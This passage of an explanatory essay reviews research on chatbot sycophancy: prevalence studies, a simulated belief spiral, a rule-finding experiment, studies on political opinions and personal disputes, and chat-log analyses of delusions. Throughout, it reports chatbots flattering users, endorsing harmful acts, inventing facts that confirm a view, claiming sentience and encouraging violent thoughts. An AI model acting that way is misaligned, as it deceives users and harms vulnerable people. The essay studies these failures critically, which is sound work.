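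The human persuaders in these experiments were strangers, so the results don't show that a chatbot could be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor. Participants also usually heard from only one side. In a real campaign, opponents would reply, possibly with chatbots of their own, and some of the effects would cancel out. Measuring the remaining effect would require a trial in which people can ignore the chatbot and hear from the other side.

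## What happens when a person and a machine reinforce each other's beliefs?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the chatbot which side to argue for. In ordinary use, a chatbot is more likely to take the user's side. This is called sycophancy when the chatbot agrees with or validates what the user says at the expense of accuracy. A user who takes that agreement as evidence becomes more certain of their view, states it more firmly, and may get even more agreement.

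### How often do chatbots agree too readily?

Chatbots can be sycophantic partly because developers adjust them according to people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that GPT-4o had shifted towards supportive but insincere answers, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

Estimates of how common sycophancy is depend on what researchers count. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reviews several. Fanous and colleagues (2025) found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2 per cent of medical and mathematical cases, but the models gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues (2025) told models things like "I believe the answer is X", where X was wrong. The models agreed 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6 to 95.1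 per cent.

These studies used questions with a right answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead looked at personal advice from 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. It used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and included only posts where the community had said yes. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. When users described harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed them 47 per cent of the time.

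Those percentages leave out replies that took no clear side. For the harmful acts, a typical model took a side on only 1,432 of 6,560 descriptions, so explicit approval made up about a tenth of its replies. The study's best-known result is that AI endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero.

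### A simulated spiral

Kartik Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked whether a sycophantic chatbot could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Their simulation, which PPC Land describes in detail, involves a user who wants to know whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are, but she starts out 50 per cent sure. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60 per cent of the time.
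2. The bot privately looks up two facts. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to safety and a 40 per cent chance of pointing to danger.
3. The bot reports one fact. An impartial bot picks at random. A sycophantic bot reports whatever will do most to support the opinion she has just stated, and may make it up.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

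A fact that points to danger is 1.5 times as probable if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so it multiplies her odds of danger by 1.5. A fact that points to safety divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the two totals matters. If she starts at 50 per cent, hearing 12 more facts for danger than for safety raises her odds to about 130 to 1, which is a credence of over 99 per cent. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral when a user becomes more than 99 per cent sure of the false answer, because she might then cancel a vaccination.

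The table shows how often each kind of bot would report a fact that points to danger.

| Bot | When the user says vaccines are dangerous | When she says they are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Always sycophantic, true facts only | 64% | 16% |
| Always sycophantic, may invent facts | 100% | 0% |

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. When the bot was always sycophantic and could invent facts, half of the users became sure of the wrong answer and half became just as sure of the right one, because the truth had no influence on what the bot said. With an impartial bot, a user would need an unlucky run of true facts to be misled, and the chance that facts pointing the wrong way ever outnumber the others by 12 is below 1 per cent. A bot that was sycophantic in only a tenth of its replies misled significantly more users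 than the impartial one. Sycophantic inventions also did more damage than random ones, because random inventions don't follow the user's opinion.

Restricting the bot to true facts helped but did not solve the problem, because the bot needs only one of its two facts to support the user's opinion. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, the chance that at least one fact agrees is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64 per cent. A user who is less than about 71 per cent sure of the false answer will, on average, drift back towards the truth, because she still often voices the true opinion and gets support for it. Above 71 per cent, she will tend to drift further away. A user who starts at 50 per cent has at most about a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophic spiral under these rules, far lower than with a bot that lies but still many times higher than with an impartial one.

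### Warning the user

The researchers also simulated a user who knows that the bot may be sycophantic but not how often. She estimates how often from its replies while she learns about vaccines. Catastrophic spirals became much rarer, at under 1.5 per cent whatever the bot's level of sycophancy. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when 10 to 50 per cent of the replies were sycophantic. When more than about 60 per cent were sycophantic, the rate of spirals fell because constant sycophancy is easy to notice.

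A user who notices the flattery is not necessarily better informed. If she decides that the bot is unreliable, she ignores it and learns nothing about vaccines, so her confidence stays close to 50 per cent. A warned user was more likely to spiral with a bot that reported only true facts than with one that made facts up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that flattery is harder to detect when the bot selects true facts.

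### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated user has no other source of information. Suppose she is already nearly convinced of the false answer and talks for 100 rounds to a sycophantic bot that reports only true facts. Roughly 64 of the facts she hears will point to danger and 36 to safety, a net gain of 28 for the false answer. If she also comes across 100 randomly chosen facts elsewhere, about 60 will point to safety and 40 to danger, which cancels 20 of the 28. With 200 outside facts, she would move back towards the truth. The spiral therefore depends on the loss of independent checks, the second part of capture, as well as on the bot.

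The experiments on advice and repetition suggest that real people also tend to change their beliefs less than the simulated user does. If each reply moved the log of her odds only half as far as it should, she would need a lead of 23 facts instead of 12. If she instead started out 90 per cent sure of the truth, the required lead would rise from 12 to 17. Chandra and colleagues found that stronger initial confidence in the truth lowered the rates but did not remove the differences between conditions.

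Other assumptions make the spiral harder to start than it would be in reality. Most people who lean towards a view will state it every time, rather than the assumed 60 per cent of the time, which gives a sycophantic bot more chances to support it.

The level of sycophancy is another weak point. To relate their results to real chatbots, Chandra and colleagues cite a sycophancy rate of 50 to 70 per cent from Fanous and colleagues. But the simulated sycophantic bot always picks the most flattering reply, and the models Fanous and colleagues tested gave up a correct answer much less often than that. A real model's training may also lead it to reply that vaccines are safe. The simulation shows that a spiral can happen without careless reasoning, but we can't use it to estimate how many users will have one.

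### Looking for a rule with a chatbot's help

Batista and Griffiths tested real people on a version of Wason's 2-4-6 puzzle. They first worked out what should happen when a chatbot chooses examples to fit a person's guess. Suppose 100 people see the same weak evidence, which makes rule A 60 per cent likely and rule B 40 per cent likely, and 60 of them guess A while 40 guess B. If a chatbot then shows each person examples that fit their own guess, and they mistake these for a fair sample, the 60 will end up almost certain of A and the 40 almost certain of B. Everyone has become more confident, but the average credence in A is still 60 per cent and the group is no closer to the truth.

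In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind sequences of three numbers, which was that all three were even. They saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 then chose a new sequence to show them, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. Wason's participants had chosen their own numbers to test.

When the researchers controlled which sequences people saw, every sequence fitted the true rule. If someone guessed "increases by two", a chatbot instructed to confirm the guess might offer 8, 10, 12, while one instructed to challenge it might offer 2, 8, 14. A third group saw random even numbers, and a fourth used GPT-5.1 with no instructions on how to choose sequences.

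| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To challenge the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| By default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People were five times as likely to find the rule with random examples as with the default chatbot. The default chatbot made its users slightly more confident, although nearly all of them were wrong. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming examples and fell by 15.8 points with challenging ones.

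More people dropped out of the random group, where 16.1 per cent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of those who saw confirming examples. People who felt lost may have been more likely to give up. Dropout can't explain the main difference, though, because about a quarter of the random group would still have found the rule even if everyone who dropped out had failed.

The results are less clear on whether confirming examples keep people from finding a rule. The difference between the confirming and challenging groups, 8.4 against 14.1 per cent, was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). The challenging examples may not have been very helpful, since 2, 8, 14 rules out "increases by two" but suggests another wrong answer, that the steps are equal. The comparison between the default chatbot and random examples was exploratory, but the gap was too large to attribute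 to chance.

Calling the default chatbot sycophantic is also partly an interpretation, because it may have offered 8, 10, 12 simply as an obvious way to continue from 2, 4, 6. A fifth group talked to a chatbot told to praise their thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8 per cent of them found the rule, about twice the rate with the default chatbot. The choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than the praise. The median participant spent 5.4 minutes on the study and had nothing at stake in the answer, so it is weak evidence about beliefs that people care about or how long the confidence lasts.

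### Political opinions and personal quarrels

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to political opinions. Its three experiments involved 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. After a brief conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people held more extreme opinions and were more certain of them. A chatbot that challenged their views had the opposite effect. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were also more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

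One-sided facts made opinions more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. If that is right, removing the compliments could make a chatbot less pleasant but no less misleading. The finding fits both Chandra's truthful but selective bot and the experiments in which chatbots persuaded people with long lists of claims. Rathje and colleagues also found that people considered the sycophantic chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased. The work was still a preprint and had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost reported on it.

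Cheng and colleagues tested the effect on disputes between people. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four situations where Reddit users had blamed the person who posted. They then read a reply that supported or criticised what they had done. In a third experiment, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a supportive or critical chatbot. The table shows how the supportive group differed from the critical one on seven-point scales.

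| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The smaller effect on real conflicts makes sense, because people already know a lot about their own quarrels and have an opinion about who was to blame. In letters to the other person, 75 per cent of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received support.

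None of these experiments included a neutral reply, so support may have made people surer that they were right, or criticism may have made them less sure. Cheng and colleagues found a neutral reply hard to write because participants often read one as agreement. The main results also concern people's intentions after one conversation, not whether they later apologised.

The second experiment answers a question that Jones's study of human and AI advisers left open. Participants read identical replies, but the researchers told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People trusted the replies less and rated them lower when told an AI had written them, but the replies affected their judgement just as much. Telling users they are talking to a machine may therefore do little to protect them from its flattery.

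Sycophancy also increased trust. In the first and third experiments, people rated the supportive AI 6 to 9 per cent higher on competence and integrity and were about 13 per cent more willing to use it again. The AI would have supported anyone, but participants often described its replies as objective or honest, and people who considered an adviser more objective were more strongly influenced by it. This is the feedback that capture requires, although the experiments did not test whether trust keeps growing over many conversations.

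### Learning a machine's bias

A feedback loop can also begin when a machine learns from biased human judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) trained AI systems on slightly biased human judgements. The systems exaggerated the bias, and people who then worked with them became more biased themselves. The bias grew more than when people interacted only with other people, and participants often did not realise how much the AI had influenced them.

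An invented example shows how this could build up. People look at faces, half of them sad, and call 54 per cent sad. A system trained on their answers labels 62 per cent sad. If people then move their answers 39 per cent of the way towards the system's, as they do on average with advice, they will call about 57 per cent of the faces sad. Developers who train the next system on those answers will start with a bias of about 7 percentage points, almost twice the original 4.

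This kind of loop doesn't need flattery, because the system makes the same error whoever is using it. It can also push many people towards that error at once, while a sycophantic chatbot pushes each user towards their own view. Developers don't normally retrain a commercial chatbot after each conversation, but its replies depend on what it and the user have already said. A long conversation could therefore develop a loop of its own.

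### Delusions after long conversations

Psychiatrists define delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Since 2025, journalists, relatives and former users have described people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. In one case, an accountant in New York with no history of mental illness became convinced he was living in a simulation. According to PPC Land, he took more ketamine on ChatGPT's advice and cut ties with his family. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* adds that the delusion lifted after he asked the chatbot follow-up questions.

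PPC Land also reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 cases, and that reports link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. The US Federal Trade Commission had received seven complaints that chatbots caused or worsened delusions or paranoia. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in a case centred on GPT-4o's sycophancy. The complaint cites an analysis of one user's logs in which the chatbot agreed with him in 86 per cent of exchanges and flattered him in 91 per cent. These are allegations, and neither the complaints nor the support group's list establishes a diagnosis or a cause.

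Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or whose families had shared their logs. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, and 21.2 per cent misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. One user died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

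The researchers looked for people who had come to harm, so these figures show how such conversations go, not how often they happen. The study also had no comparison group. If a chatbot flatters most of its users most of the time, 80 per cent may be normal, and something else would have to explain why these 19 people became deluded.

### Who influences whom?

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used chat logs from 19 people to study whether the chatbot contributed to delusions or only echoed the user. A language model checked 390,447 messages and labelled about 15 per cent of the users' and 29 per cent of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of another.

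| Influence | Initial strength (log odds) | Turns until it halves |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

A strength of 1.25 multiplies the odds by about 3.5. The user's influence on the chatbot was by far the strongest at first but faded fastest. The chatbot's influence on the user lasted longer. It too would be mostly gone after three turns, but it could build up when delusional messages came close together. Averaged over the conversations, the largest accumulated influence was the chatbot's on itself, meaning that once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so.

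When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the statistical model, it fitted the logs much worse. They point out that this does not prove causation. One message can help predict another because both belong to the same conversation about, say, a secret theory of physics. The labels could add to the problem because the language model read the three previous messages when judging each one, so a delusional message from the chatbot might have made the user's ambiguous reply look delusional. Human raters agreed only moderately on the labels.

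An experiment would settle the matter, but researchers can't ethically try to make people deluded. A safer test would be to relabel the users' messages without showing the labelers the chatbot's replies, and see whether the apparent influence remains.

### Cause, aggravation or coincidence?

A chatbot could cause a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. It could also worsen or prolong an illness that was already developing, or simply become part of the illness. People have long worked new technology into their delusions. A psychiatric paper of 1919 described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Radio and television later appeared in similar delusions, but they didn't necessarily make anyone ill.

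Timing alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Someone who is becoming ill may sleep less, withdraw from friends and spend whole nights with a chatbot, so heavy use could be an early symptom as well as a cause. Reports that a person had no history of mental illness are relevant, but that is true of anyone having a first episode. Even when a chatbot's reply encouraged a delusion, a better reply might not have prevented it. As Mehta and colleagues note, contradicting a deluded person often doesn't work, which makes these cases different from the conspiracy theories that chatbots can talk people out of.

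There is still little clinical evidence. Moore and colleagues cite one published case study of a single person's delusions, and a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients who indicated that a chatbot may have harmed their mental health. Those patients did not necessarily have delusions, and the count leaves out anyone who didn't tell their doctor about using a chatbot.

The totals are hard to interpret without base rates. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 adults develop a psychotic illness each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Among 100 million chatbot users, 20,000 would become ill in a year even if chatbots were harmless, and many of them would have been talking to one at the time. A list of 300 cases therefore can't show that there are more than expected, but it can't rule out a large increase either, because 2,000 extra cases would be easy to miss among 20,000.

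Developers can see far more conversations than anyone else. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 700 in every million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate comes from the company's own analysis of messages, not from diagnoses, and does not measure how many of these people would have shown the same signs without ChatGPT.

The risk may differ between models. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants noted that GPT-4o sometimes claimed to be conscious and reinforced delusions, whereas GPT-5 generally challenged false claims, though it sometimes began with a phrase that seemed to validate the belief it then corrected. At least ten of the 19 people in Mehta's sample had mostly used GPT-4o, so their logs may not reflect how newer systems behave.

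Comparing the same users before and after a developer makes its chatbot less agreeable could help show whether sycophancy causes or worsens delusions. If it does, signs of delusions should become less common after the change. They should not change much if chatbot use only coincides with the illness. A company could check this in its own records, but it would have to count signs only in users' messages, because the chatbot's replies would change with the model anyway. Clinics could help by asking every new patient with psychosis, and similar people who are well, about their chatbot use.
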